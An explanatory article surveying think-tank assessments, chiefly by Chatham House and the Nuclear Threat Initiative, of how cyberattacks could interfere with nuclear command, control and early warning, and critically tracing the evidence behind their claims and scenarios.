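# Independent assessments of the cyber vulnerability of nuclear command and control in nuclear-armed states

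## Nuclear command and control, and what outside researchers can see of it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide whether to fire its own weapons and transmit the order. Much of it runs on computers, and since the 2010s researchers at think tanks and universities have studied how a cyberattack might interfere with it. An intruder might make a warning screen show missiles that nobody has launched, block a leader's communications with the forces, or tamper with a component before it goes into a weapon. The researchers work from public sources, so how much they can establish depends on how much of the system those sources describe.

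The United States has published far more about its NC3 than any other nuclear-armed state. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of some 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a forecast that maintaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) sorts these into sensors, command posts, communications links and the nuclear forces themselves. The system grew programme by programme from the 1950s. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2019), by the former Pentagon official John Harvey, describes electronics that range from modern to 1960s vintage.

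### One warning, from satellite to launch crew

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) uses public documents and interviews with retired officials to piece together what would happen if an adversary fired ballistic missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and send the data to ground stations. These would process the data and pass the result to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning organisation in Colorado; to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM would then judge how confident they were that the attack was real and tell their commanders.

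Roughly ten minutes after launch, large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain can pick up the missiles in flight. This second detection matters because of dual phenomenology, the rule that two independent kinds of sensor should confirm a warning of attack. A glint of sunlight may trigger a heat sensor, but it produces no radar echo. The rule's weak point is that the sensors work independently but their data come together in the same warning network. Unal and Lewis (2018), in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, point out that interference with the main nodes of that network would at the very least make officials lose confidence in the double check.

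Meanwhile officers assemble an emergency conference. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that it starts with advisers, then adds more senior people and, if necessary, the president. In a massive surprise attack, the president would probably join immediately. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. A military aide carries a case with a book of prepared strike options, and the president may pick one, ask for something else, or wait.

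To order a strike, the US president proves his or her identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon command centre then turns the decision into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with a sealed card from their own safe. If the codes match, they can launch the missiles, which cannot be recalled afterwards. Land-based missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and submarines can fire in about fifteen minutes.

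All of this has to happen quickly. A missile from Russia needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer to shore might need half that. A Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The hurry comes from launch on warning, a posture that lets a state fire its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral, explains that the United States built this ability so that it could respond before losing most of its forces and the system that commands them. Critics answer that the country received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that haste could turn another one into a real war. Defenders say that a president can always choose to wait, and Harvey adds that waiting is less risky than it once was because more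 of the warheads are now at sea, where a surprise attack is unlikely to reach them. Time pressure still favors a quick launch. Knight-Boyle notes that a president might order one before the radars had reported anything, in which case the second sensor would provide no protection against a false alarm.

### Always and never

Cortino and Murphy describe two conflicting requirements. The system must be able to carry out a presidential launch order under any conditions, but it must never let a weapon launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. The arrangements for land-based missiles are a compromise between the two. Five two-officer crews together control a squadron of fifty missiles, and any two crews can launch them by turning their keys. One rogue crew therefore cannot launch them on its own, but the missiles would still launch if the other three crews refused or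 were dead.

Measures to ensure that nuclear weapons can be used when authorised often directly weaken safeguards against unauthorised use, and vice versa. Feaver and Geers describe an example from the 1950s in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. American planners feared that a surprise attack might kill the president or cut the lines to the forces, leaving intact weapons that nobody had authority to fire. President Eisenhower therefore gave certain commanders advance written permission to use nuclear weapons in defined circumstances if they could not get a decision in time, a practice known as pre-delegation. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders held such authority. Pre-delegation made retaliation more certain, but it required these commanders to have everything needed to issue a valid order, so any of them could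 also have issued an unauthorised order that looked genuine to everyone further down the chain of command.

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters a code from higher authority. Feaver and Geers write that such systems "separate possession from usability". A locked weapon is of little use to a thief or a disobedient officer, but also to a loyal officer whose code never arrives. Pre-delegation therefore works only if the commander already has the means to open the lock, which removes much of the lock's protection.

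Attackers can target either requirement. An enabling attack is intended to cause a launch or detonation, and a disabling attack is intended to stop weapons from working or orders from arriving. Computer security involves the same trade-off as the locks, because an extra authentication step makes a forged order harder to pass off but also gives a saboteur another step to break.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear force. Arceneaux argues that states endanger this stability when they delegate launch authority to lower-level commanders early in a crisis, because nuclear use becomes more likely even if neither side has crossed a declared red line. A government that doubts whether its communications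 would survive a cyberattack has a reason to delegate in this way, so fear of a disabling attack could weaken the safeguards against unauthorised launch even if the attack never came.

### Kinds of cyber interference

Unal and Lewis distinguish three ways of interfering with information. In data manipulation, an intruder alters genuine information on its way to missiles or their operators. In spoofing, the intruder invents information and makes it appear to come from a legitimate source, without the receiver noticing. Jamming traditionally means drowning a radio signal in noise, but Unal and Lewis use "cyber jamming" to mean a denial-of-service attack, which blocks a channel. An operator can usually tell that a link has gone dead, whereas a good spoof looks like an ordinary message. Unal and Lewis therefore single out spoofing as the method that could "hijack decision-making".

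Supply-chain compromise is tampering with hardware or software before it is installed. It can bypass an air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks, because a flaw can arrive inside a new chip. The separation may also not be constant. Unal and Lewis give the example of missile submarines, which are reputed to be safely cut off while submerged but come into port for maintenance, where people connect equipment to them. They list thirteen areas of nuclear weapons systems, from command links to weather data, that such methods might reach.

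Some of the equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap known as entanglement. Harvey observes that an attack meant only to hamper conventional troops by targeting a US communications satellite would also degrade the nuclear messages that pass through it.

### Three institutions and the meaning of "independent"

Much of the policy literature on the subject comes from three organisations. One is Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, a London think tank funded by membership fees, donations and research grants, some of them from governments. It publishes policy research and hosts discussions between officials and experts.

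Former US senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington in 2001. It does research and campaigns. According to NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026), 47% of its revenue in 2025 came from individuals, 31% from foundations, 19% from corporations and 3% from governments. It takes no money from the US government, though its donors that year included the British Foreign Office. It also tries to persuade nuclear-armed states to hold fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive national reviews of the safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use.

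The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), founded in 1966, collects data and publishes analysis from open sources. The Swedish government provides much of its core funding, and outside sponsors pay for particular projects. For example, the German Foreign Office funded Su and colleagues' work on artificial intelligence.

These bodies are independent in that they do not belong to the governments or militaries that run the arsenals, and they reach their own conclusions. Unlike safety inspectors, who can enter a site and take measurements, their researchers have no access to classified systems and have tested none of them. They base any judgment that a system is vulnerable on what is publicly known about its design, its age and the record of similar equipment.

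These outside researchers also have ties to people who did have access, and to one another. NTI drew its 2018 findings from a study group of former officials, military leaders and technical experts that included a former head of STRATCOM, according to NTI's *Developing Options to Address Cyber Threats to Nuclear Weapons*. Patricia Lewis, co-author of the Chatham House paper, and Jessica Mathews, whom NTI lists among its emeritus directors, were both on SIPRI's governing board in 2025.

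### The evidence open to outsiders

Official audits are the strongest evidence because auditors can examine things that outsiders cannot. In the most important one here, from 2013, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not count on its most important computer systems to keep working if a skilled and well-funded opponent attacked them. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) rests much of NTI's case on this judgement, and its foreword calls the vulnerability of nuclear weapons a fact. That goes somewhat further than the board did in the passages the report quotes, where its finding concerned military computing in general. On the nuclear deterrent, the board called for immediate action to assess whether the weapons could survive the worst cyber threats and to assure leaders that they could, which suggests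 that the question was still open. Congress has since required a yearly assessment of the cyber resilience of NC3 and ordered the fail-safe review that the US government carried out between 2022 and 2024.

Published doctrine is a second source, but a less impartial one, because a government that wants to deter attack has good reason to sound confident. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review acknowledged the cyber threat to NC3 but described the system as "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that this can, at best, be true only of the moment when someone checked the system.

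Retired officials fill in what the documents leave out. They can be frank, as when Harvey writes that the cyber vulnerability of NC3 "causes one to lose sleep at night". They can also contradict each other. Some people with experience of the process say that the first warning might reach the president as a direct call to a mobile phone, while the two former officials whom Knight-Boyle interviewed insist that the warning follows a formal procedure.

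Press reports are weaker evidence still. Unal and Lewis recount a newspaper story that Britain's new aircraft carrier ran an outdated version of Windows, and the defence ministry's later statement that its systems were up to date. Outsiders cannot tell which account was right.

Past malfunctions are better documented. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer cite a faulty computer chip that produced a false alarm in 1980 and a hardware failure that cut contact with fifty missiles in 2010. These incidents show that such failures are possible, but Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer only infer that an attacker could cause one deliberately. They state that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system by the time they wrote. Unal and Lewis, in the same year, cited reports that the United States had infiltrated North Korea's missile systems and caused tests to fail. The two statements are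 consistent only if press accounts of a secret operation do not count as disclosure, or if a test missile does not count as a nuclear weapons system.

The last kind of evidence, expert workshops, is the hardest to weigh because readers see the conclusions but not the discussion. NTI's study group met twice, in September 2016 and June 2017, and worked through four scenarios its members considered plausible. Members commented on the draft report but did not have to agree with all of it.

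Nearly all of this material is American. Unal and Lewis acknowledge that their account of command and control relies mainly on US information and that very little is available on other nuclear-armed states. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer concentrate on the United States by choice and call it an "unavoidable assumption" that other countries face similar problems. That assumption is reasonable for computers in general but less safe for command systems, which differ a good deal from country to country. Su and colleagues note that in China even the term NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, whereas Americans use it for the whole apparatus of warning, decision and control.

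The public record on US nuclear command and control is incomplete too. Feaver and Geers report that the public does not know whether any US commander still holds pre-delegated launch authority. Published accounts also disagree on simpler matters, such as how the president's airborne command posts, four converted Boeing 747s, are kept ready. Cortino and Murphy write that one of the four is always in the air, while Knight-Boyle writes that one is always ready to take off within minutes.

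## Chatham House's 2018 survey of vulnerable points

When Unal and Lewis published their Chatham House paper in January 2018, they thought specialists in nuclear policy had paid little attention to cyber risk. The core of the paper is a list of thirteen potentially vulnerable areas. Lewis and Unal had first published the list a year earlier in a chapter of *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks*, a volume that Borrie, Caughley and Wan (2017) edited for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

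In the chapter they called the thirteen items "cyber vulnerable technologies", but in the paper they wrote only that these areas could be vulnerable. The softer wording is easier to defend because they report no tests of the items. Their other main source was a July 2017 meeting at Chatham House of specialists in nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and AI.

### The thirteen areas

Unal and Lewis give the thirteen in no obvious order. The table sorts them by function.

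| Function | Areas on the list |
|---|---|
| Warning and intelligence | Centres that gather and interpret intelligence |
| Orders and reports | Links between command centres; links from command stations to missiles and the platforms that carry them; links between allied command centres; telemetry, the data that missiles send back |
| Targeting and navigation | Targeting information for loading before launch; targeting, position and timing data from satellites; targeting information from ground stations; position data for launch platforms such as submarines; weather data |
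| Production and supply | Computer technology in laboratories and assembly plants; computer technology in transport; robotic systems in the nuclear infrastructure |

The first row omits early-warning satellites and radars, although Unal and Lewis discuss them later in the paper. They think an attacker could manipulate either kind of sensor, and that satellites are more exposed because of the data they send down. A false warning could prompt a leader to retaliate for an attack that had not happened. Unal and Lewis cite a Cold War case in which someone left a training tape in a NORAD computer and US commanders briefly believed that 200 Soviet missiles were on their way.

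Interference could also cause delay. Officials who suspect that someone has hacked the warning network may disbelieve a true report, or use up the few minutes they have by checking it. Lewis and Unal suggest that this loss of certainty may be the most significant effect. Doubt is not always harmful, though, and they praise Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly decided in 1983 that his computers were wrong about incoming American missiles. His distrust of the machines may have prevented a disaster.

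A blocked link delays orders, and a forged order might cause an unauthorised launch. False telemetry could hide a fault in a missile or indicate one that doesn't exist, and a broken link between allied command centres could delay consultation. There is some evidence that orders could be forged in practice. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, described a case in a *New York Times* article that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017). Military officials told Blair that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon had found a security hole that could have let hackers take control of a radio transmitter in Maine, which the Navy used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would confirm any unexpected order through a second source before accepting it.

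Unal and Lewis describe this safeguard as a requirement that the submarine surface and validate the order. They also note that two-way communication can reveal a submarine's location. The check therefore takes time and reduces the concealment that protects the submarine.

Bad targeting or navigation data would affect how a leader's decision is carried out more than the decision itself. A president could decide sensibly and the missile could still go to the wrong place, and Unal and Lewis warn that nobody might notice the tampering until launch. Their 2017 chapter illustrates the general danger with a 2016 accident, in which a software fault made fifteen GPS satellites broadcast signals that were wrong by 13 millionths of a second, and telecommunications systems suffered thousands of errors over twelve hours. It is less clear how much this matters for nuclear missiles. Lewis and Unal write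 that many missile systems "depend heavily" on satellite navigation, but they describe the guidance of one of their examples, the Trident missile, as otherwise self-contained.

Tampering in a laboratory or factory happens long before any decision. Private companies do much of the work on American and British nuclear weapons, and hackers breached the contractors General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman several times in 2010. A tampered computer chip might leak data while appearing to work normally, corrupt the data, or stop working. Companies may keep quiet about a breach to protect their share price or avoid lawsuits, so a government may not learn of it. Unal and Lewis see the same weakness in other countries, citing the imported parts in a North Korean rocket.

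As a result, a leader in a crisis could doubt whether the weapons would work, or be falsely confident that they would. If an attacker has secretly disabled some of the weapons, the defender still trusts them and the attacker no longer fears them. Unal and Lewis argue that both sides might then take more risks.

Lewis and Unal deliberately did not rank the thirteen areas, leaving that to a future study. They argued that a successful attack on any of the areas could compromise an entire system. That is hard to accept for every area. Wrong weather data might leave a submarine in a poor hiding place, whereas a forged launch order might start a war. In 2017 they had written that some attacks on data are far more serious than others, and had distinguished the theft of information from interference with the systems that control equipment.

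### The case against air gaps

Unal and Lewis give three pieces of evidence that the air gap, the traditional answer to such worries, is not enough. Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached isolated machines by USB stick. In 2014 researchers used radio signals and a mobile phone to bridge the gap to an isolated network. In 2016 a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel got data out of an isolated computer through the sound of its cooling fans.

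Stuxnet is by far the best of these examples because it physically damaged equipment in a heavily protected nuclear plant. The fan experiment concerns leaking secrets out of a system, which is very different from getting a false order into one. Lewis and Unal add that submarines receive various electromagnetic signals, including weather updates, any of which might suffer interference.

All this supports the conclusion that an air gap makes an attack harder but not impossible. Unal and Lewis want states to stop relying on the gap and to add further layers of security, but their argument gives no reason to connect isolated systems to the internet. In 2017 they had allowed that technical defences, air gaps and rigorous training might be enough to prevent serious harm, but the 2018 paper no longer includes that possibility.

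They have also given different accounts of who could carry out such an attack. In 2017 they wrote that cyberattacks on satellites gave small governments and terrorist groups new opportunities for high-impact attacks. The 2018 paper lists other states first among the threats but also includes criminals, terrorists and lone hackers. Two months later, Unal wrote in *Cyber Armageddon* (2018) that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would require "extraordinary state-level capabilities". If so, air gaps and similar barriers still keep out nearly everyone except a few governments.

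### Likelihood without numbers

Unal and Lewis call the likelihood of attempted attacks "relatively high and increasing", and later write that the probabilities are hard to quantify. A risk can be growing even if no one can put a number on it, but Unal and Lewis offer little evidence of growth. They mention the reported American operation against North Korea's missiles and several attacks on other kinds of computer system, and they assume that major states are already aiming some of their cyber operations at nuclear weapons.

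The word "attempted" also matters, because a cyberattack can end in a nuclear launch only if the attacker tries, gets in, creates a convincing false warning or order, and gets it past the people who check it. Even if attempts are very common, the chance of a launch could be tiny or worryingly large, depending on how likely the other steps are. The paper gives no estimate for any of them.

Because the risks cannot be quantified, Unal and Lewis propose a qualitative assessment. Analysts would describe in words the levels of threat (who might attack, and how capable they are), vulnerability (where they might get in) and consequence (what would follow). They present this as a new approach, although they had asked for much the same thing in 2017. They do not assess any of the thirteen areas this way.

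The transmitter in Maine illustrates how a risk assessment might separate threat, vulnerability and consequence. The threat was an outside hacker skilled enough to exploit the security hole, and the hole was the vulnerability. Before the Navy changed its rules, the worst consequence was that a crew might obey a forged order. After the change, a forged order would more probably cause a delay while the crew looked for confirmation. The new rules for crews made the consequences less severe, and would have done so even if the transmitter had remained just as easy to attack. A list of vulnerable equipment would not show this kind of protection.

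### Three claims traced to their sources

The 2018 paper's 86 footnotes cite official documents and academic articles, but also many news stories and trade websites. Three of the paper's more striking claims look weaker when traced to their sources.

The first concerns the silos of the Minuteman III, America's land-based nuclear missile. Unal and Lewis write that "a report issued by the Obama administration" revealed potential vulnerabilities linked to the silos' internet connection. They cite Blair, but he mentions no such report in his article. Blair writes that after fifty missiles lost contact with their crews in 2010, President Obama had investigators look for similar weaknesses, and that officials involved in the search described what it found. One finding was that hackers could have used the internet connections to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days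 or weeks to repair. This would have disabled the missiles, not launched them.

The Air Force had given Congress a much more reassuring account. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyber Secure*, Lieutenant General James Kowalski told senators that a study lasting about a year had found Minuteman to be "an invulnerable system" against intrusion into its command and control. He added that some supporting systems might have had weaknesses and that the Air Force had closed those gaps. He said this several years before Blair's article, while he still headed Air Force Global Strike Command. He had left for Strategic Command by about autumn 2013, judging by his speech to military associations in Washington (Kowalski 2014).

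Both men may have been describing the same problem, a fault found in supporting equipment and then fixed. But one account comes from unnamed officials and the other from a command assessing its own work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem was the same.

Accounts of the 2010 failure differ. Blair writes that the crews could not have fired the missiles for nearly an hour. In an official account, Cronk writes that contact was lost for nearly 45 minutes. The Associated Press (2010) reported that the Air Force said at the time that it never lost the ability to launch. Blair's claim about the crews and the Air Force's statement could both be true if another command post was able to fire the missiles.

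The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that delays to Sentinel, the missile due to replace Minuteman, will keep Minuteman in service longer than planned. Minuteman's security will therefore matter for longer too. Air Force officials have told the GAO that the missile could feasibly last until 2050, though problems with parts and suppliers would grow, according to Bloomberg Government's *Aging US ICBM Could Be Extended Until 2050, Air Force Tells GAO* (2025).

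The second claim is about Patriot, a conventional air-defence missile. Unal and Lewis write that German Patriots stationed in Turkey "were reported to have been hacked in 2015" and describe two vulnerabilities mentioned in the press. They leave out the German defence ministry's denial, which was public on the same day as one of the two articles they cite. Abbany (2015), in *Has Germany's Patriot missile system been hacked?*, reported that the ministry had looked into the story and called it baseless. The editor of the small newspaper that broke the story stood by it, citing a source within the German armed forces sector, but said that Patriot took up only "four or five lines" of a longer investigation. Sandro Gaycken, a security expert who had advised the German government, had heard that the incident never happened but thought such a hack was conceivable.

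No firmer evidence seems to have emerged since. Van Benthem and Lahmann's *Alleged hacking of Patriot missiles (2014-2015)*, an entry in an online guide to international cyber law, still calls the hack alleged and lists the suspected attacker as unknown. It cites the Chatham House paper, one of its three sources, to explain what the supposedly vulnerable component does. Both accounts of the hack go back to the same few lines in one newspaper, so they don't independently confirm the story.

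The third claim is wrong. Unal and Lewis write that Russia had developed an autonomous submarine, known to the Pentagon as Kanyon, that could launch ballistic missiles. They cite a futurist's blog and an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik about a drone control system for destroyers. Within weeks, the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review described a Russian weapon under development as a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo. The torpedo, which Russia later named Poseidon, carries its own warhead and does not launch missiles. The difference matters for the paper's argument about automation because an uncrewed submarine carrying ballistic missiles would raise much harder questions about who controls the launch than a torpedo sent towards a single target.

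In all three cases the paper makes the danger look greater, or better documented, than its sources justify. This weakens its suggestion that real incidents have already confirmed its list of thirteen areas. The list itself is still sound, because it rests on the general point that an attacker can interfere with anything that handles digital data.

### Eighteen scenarios, or seventy-two

Unal and Lewis advise governments to prepare by working through possible attacks. They reason that because nine countries have nuclear weapons, there are "at a minimum, 18 scenarios" with two actors, an aggressor and a defender. They do not explain the figure, but they appear to have multiplied nine by two, counting each country once as aggressor and once as defender. That would be a count of roles rather than scenarios, because each scenario needs a particular aggressor and a particular defender.

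Nine countries make 36 pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2). Each pair gives two scenarios, since a Chinese attack on American systems is a different problem from an American attack on Chinese ones, for a total of 72. That is four times the stated figure, which is technically correct only because it is qualified with "at a minimum". Blair also asks whether a foreign agent could launch one country's missiles at another. If all three parties are nuclear-armed states, there are 504 ways to fill the roles (9 × 8 × 7). None of these totals includes terrorists or criminals, whom Unal and Lewis also count as possible attackers.

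The larger count of 72 scenarios changes what the paper's call for country-specific study would involve. Each country is the defender in eight of them. The paper's evidence on command and control is mostly American, so it applies mainly to the eight scenarios in which the United States is the target and much less to the other 64. Combining the 72 scenarios with the thirteen unranked areas would produce 936 cases, too many for anyone to study in detail.

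Many pairings of attacker and defender, such as Britain attacking French missiles, would not be worth studying. It would be more practical to start with nine studies, one of each country as defender, because a system has the same weak points whoever attacks it. Analysts would then need to add the attackers that each country has real reason to fear, because the consequences depend on the pair. A false warning is more dangerous between neighbours whose missiles can arrive within a few minutes, or where the defender plans to launch on warning.

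### What Unal and Lewis recommend

Many of the recommendations are meant to help leaders cope with information they can't fully trust. Unal and Lewis want more time for decisions, more people involved in them and more sharing of intelligence. They recommend keeping both digital and analogue routes for command and control, so that one still works if the other fails. They also say that leaders should take part in exercises with uncertain information and little time, instead of sending deputies, and that governments should set up hotlines for cyber incidents and might need to put a cybersecurity team on each submarine patrol.

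The survey also recommends that designers consider security from the start and throughout a weapon's life, and that governments stress-test components before relying on them. This advice is sensible, but it comes decades late for weapons already in service.

The advice about time and people is hard to follow. Unal and Lewis do not explain how a state that plans to launch on warning would find the extra time. Blair's answer is to take American and Russian missiles off high alert. Bringing more people into the decision would make it harder to fool everyone, but it would also give an attacker more communications to block, and in the United States it would require changing the president's sole authority to order a strike.

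Hotlines present a different difficulty because the caller may have to admit that someone has broken into a nuclear system, and the other side has to believe it. Unal and Lewis doubt that nuclear-armed governments, except perhaps Britain and the United States, will be open with one another about such weaknesses. They also recognise that a government agency that discovers a software flaw may prefer to keep it secret for use against an enemy rather than have it fixed.

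### From national arsenals to NATO

The list of thirteen includes links between allied command centres. Unal and Lewis were worried about NATO in 2018, when they found uneven awareness of the problem among its 29 members and "little appetite" to deal with it. A nuclear alliance also depends on the countries that host its weapons. In the 2017 chapter, Lewis and Unal recall that during the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, Incirlik airbase, where the United States keeps nuclear weapons, repeatedly lost outside power over several days. The cause was beyond American control, though it was not a cyberattack.

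In 2019, Chatham House published a study of NATO's use of space. NATO owns no satellites. It runs a few ground stations and terminals and asks its members for the data and services it needs, so it relies on national governments to keep the satellites secure. To show how much modern forces depend on space, Chatham House cited a rise in the share of American munitions guided by space-based means, from 10% in the 1990–91 Gulf War to 68% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is poor evidence about nuclear forces, because the munitions were all conventional and the figure includes laser-guided and infrared-guided weapons, which do not need a satellite to find their target.

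In 2020 Afina, Inverarity and Unal followed with a paper on NATO's command, control and communication systems. They wanted to provide more public information about cyber risks to the alliance's nuclear mission and to inform policy in the member states, where most of the relevant decisions are made.

UNIDIR shifted its focus from vulnerable equipment to how an incident might escalate. *The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Wan, Kastelic and Krabill, 2021) examines how cyber operations and nuclear forces interact, and UNIDIR's *The Cyber–Nuclear Nexus* (2023) summarises a workshop on the paths that could lead from one to the other. The people involved in these studies overlap a good deal. Wilfred Wan co-edited the 2017 volume, commented on the 2018 Chatham House paper, co-wrote UNIDIR's 2021 follow-up, and later co-wrote SIPRI's 2025 study of AI and nuclear weapons.

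## The Nuclear Threat Initiative's scenarios, US–Russia dialogue and fail-safe reviews

NTI published its own assessment in September 2018, eight months after the Chatham House paper, in which Unal and Lewis listed thirteen vulnerable areas. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer instead described four short scenarios of attacks on nuclear weapons systems. After each one, they asked "Could it happen?" and answered with precedents that readers can check.

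### The study group

The group that NTI convened in 2016 had three co-chairs and thirty other members. They included Eugene Habiger, a former head of STRATCOM, retired admirals, former Pentagon officials, and academics such as Scott Sagan of Stanford and Andrew Futter of Leicester. Based on the affiliations listed in the report, thirteen of the thirty-three, including all three co-chairs, held or had held a post at NTI. NTI staff wrote the text and members did not have to endorse it, so being listed does not mean that a member agreed with it.

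At the first of their two meetings, members confirmed that the cyber threat deserved concern and began to identify the attacks that could do the most harm. At the second, they analysed four scenarios that Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call the "highest-consequence" threats. NTI therefore selected the scenarios for severity, not likelihood. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that likelihood varies between the scenarios and will change over time, and they give no figure for any of them.

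Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer define a cyberattack as any deliberate action to alter, disrupt, deceive, degrade or destroy a computer system or the information in it. This definition excludes spying alone, which NTI later worried about a good deal.

### Four scenarios

The first scenario takes place in the middle of the night, during a crisis with Russia. NORAD's screens fill with incoming missiles. Officials know that an intruder may have spoofed the warning, but the president has only minutes to decide, so they have no time to find out. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that this could "absolutely" happen, although they accept that the warning systems are well protected.

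The scenarios have precedents in two accidents. In 1980 American warning systems showed missiles on their way to the United States, and officers traced the alarm to a failed computer chip in the few minutes before the president would have had to order a response. In 1983 the Soviet system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five missiles, but Petrov refused to believe the alarm. The 1983 error began in a sensor, and dual phenomenology, which checks one type of sensor against another, exists to catch such errors. The 1980 chip failed at NORAD, which receives the sensors' reports, and a second sensor helps less there if its reports pass through the same faulty equipment. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that someone might cause either kind of error deliberately, by tampering with infrared sensors before delivery or feeding false alerts into the warning computers.

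The two accidents show that a false warning can reach the people who advise on a launch, although people caught the mistake both times. Unlike a faulty chip, an attacker could wait for a moment when leaders already expected an attack and could try to make the false data consistent. The accidents don't show how much harder such a warning would be to catch.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think the most plausible culprit is a non-state group or a third party. They do not explain why, but Russia would gain nothing by convincing the United States that Russian missiles were on the way. They add in a footnote that a hostile state would more probably disrupt the warning system to hide a real attack. A terrorist group might want to start a nuclear war between other countries, but it is unlikely to have the "extraordinary state-level capabilities" that Unal thought such an attack would need. A third government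 might have the motive and the means, but Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer do not suggest one.

In the second story, the Russians receive an unlikely warning. Their commanders try frantically to reach the Americans, but the communication lines are down. The same scenario covers attacks on links between leaders and their forces, links between operators and weapons, and satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Leaders might launch because they misread the situation and have no way to calm it, or they might lose confidence that a launch order would arrive. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call all this plausible. They name no likely culprit, though a state at war would have the clearest reason to attack the shared satellites.

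Apart from the 2010 loss of contact with fifty American missiles, the precedents come from the electricity industry. In 2015 attackers who targeted Ukraine's power grid also flooded a power company's phone lines, so customers calling about the blackout could not get through. In 2003 a computer worm called Slammer reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio and shut down a safety display for five hours. Both incidents support the point that blocking a channel is fairly easy, but they are weak guides to NC3 because a customer helpline has to accept calls from anyone, and the United States has many separate ways of sending a launch order.

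In the third scenario, someone gets past a company's background checks and hides malicious code in a part for a weapon or its delivery system, where it could lie dormant until a crisis. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer judge that the "more likely and most dangerous" outcome is that the owner finds the code. Leaders would then have to guess who put it there, how many other weapons contained it and whether an attack was about to follow. In the most extreme case, which Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider the least likely, an enemy might feel bold enough to strike, or the United States might feel it had to use its weapons before it lost them. A false claim to have planted such code could do similar damage if people believed it, and would require no access to the weapons.

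Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer offer no case of anyone tampering with a nuclear weapon. They cite a 2016 workshop at which industry speakers agreed that malware could enter the defence supply chain, and a warning from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for warheads, about foreign suppliers. They also cite press reports that the Obama administration planned to plant cyber weapons in Russian infrastructure, and that Russian hackers had gained a foothold in American and European infrastructure. States clearly want to leave code in each other's systems for later use, but it is less clear whether they could get it into a warhead, since secure factories make many of the key parts. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer are less confident about the parts in NC3 systems.

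In the last scenario, a European country that hosts American nuclear weapons is in political turmoil. The security systems at the base fail, and weeks later a weapon is found to be missing. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer do not identify the thief and say only that the scenario "should be of concern", a milder verdict than they gave the others. Their precedent is Incirlik in 2016, where the power was cut, American aircraft could not fly, and the Turkish authorities detained the base's commander on suspicion of joining the coup. Nobody stole a weapon there, so Incirlik is a precedent for chaos in a host country but not for a cyberattack that helps a thief. For that, they rely on cases of hackers defeating access controls elsewhere.

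Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also mention a forged order that leads to an unauthorised launch. They call this "less credible than other scenarios", though they say the risk may grow. They don't explain why it is less credible, but one obvious reason is that a forger would need the authentication codes that crews check against a sealed card. The vulnerability that the Pentagon found in its Maine transmitter in the 1990s suggests that the danger was once more serious, but they do not discuss that case. NTI was more worried that a hacker would mislead the people authorised to launch the missiles than that he would launch them himself, as in the popular picture.

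### Why NTI thought better security would not be enough

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer want governments to keep improving their computer security, but argue that this will never give leaders enough confidence. Upgrades keep adding digital parts to the weapons, and much of the manufacturing takes place outside secure factories. The systems depend on things that defence officials do not control, such as the electricity grid. An employee may let malware in, deliberately or by accident. They write that governments should therefore assume their systems may already be compromised.

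All this shows that perfect security is impossible, which few people dispute, but not how much security is enough. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer never define the "sufficient confidence" that they think technical measures cannot provide. Their argument is most convincing for false warnings, because a president with less than ten minutes to decide cannot wait for an investigation, however good the software is.

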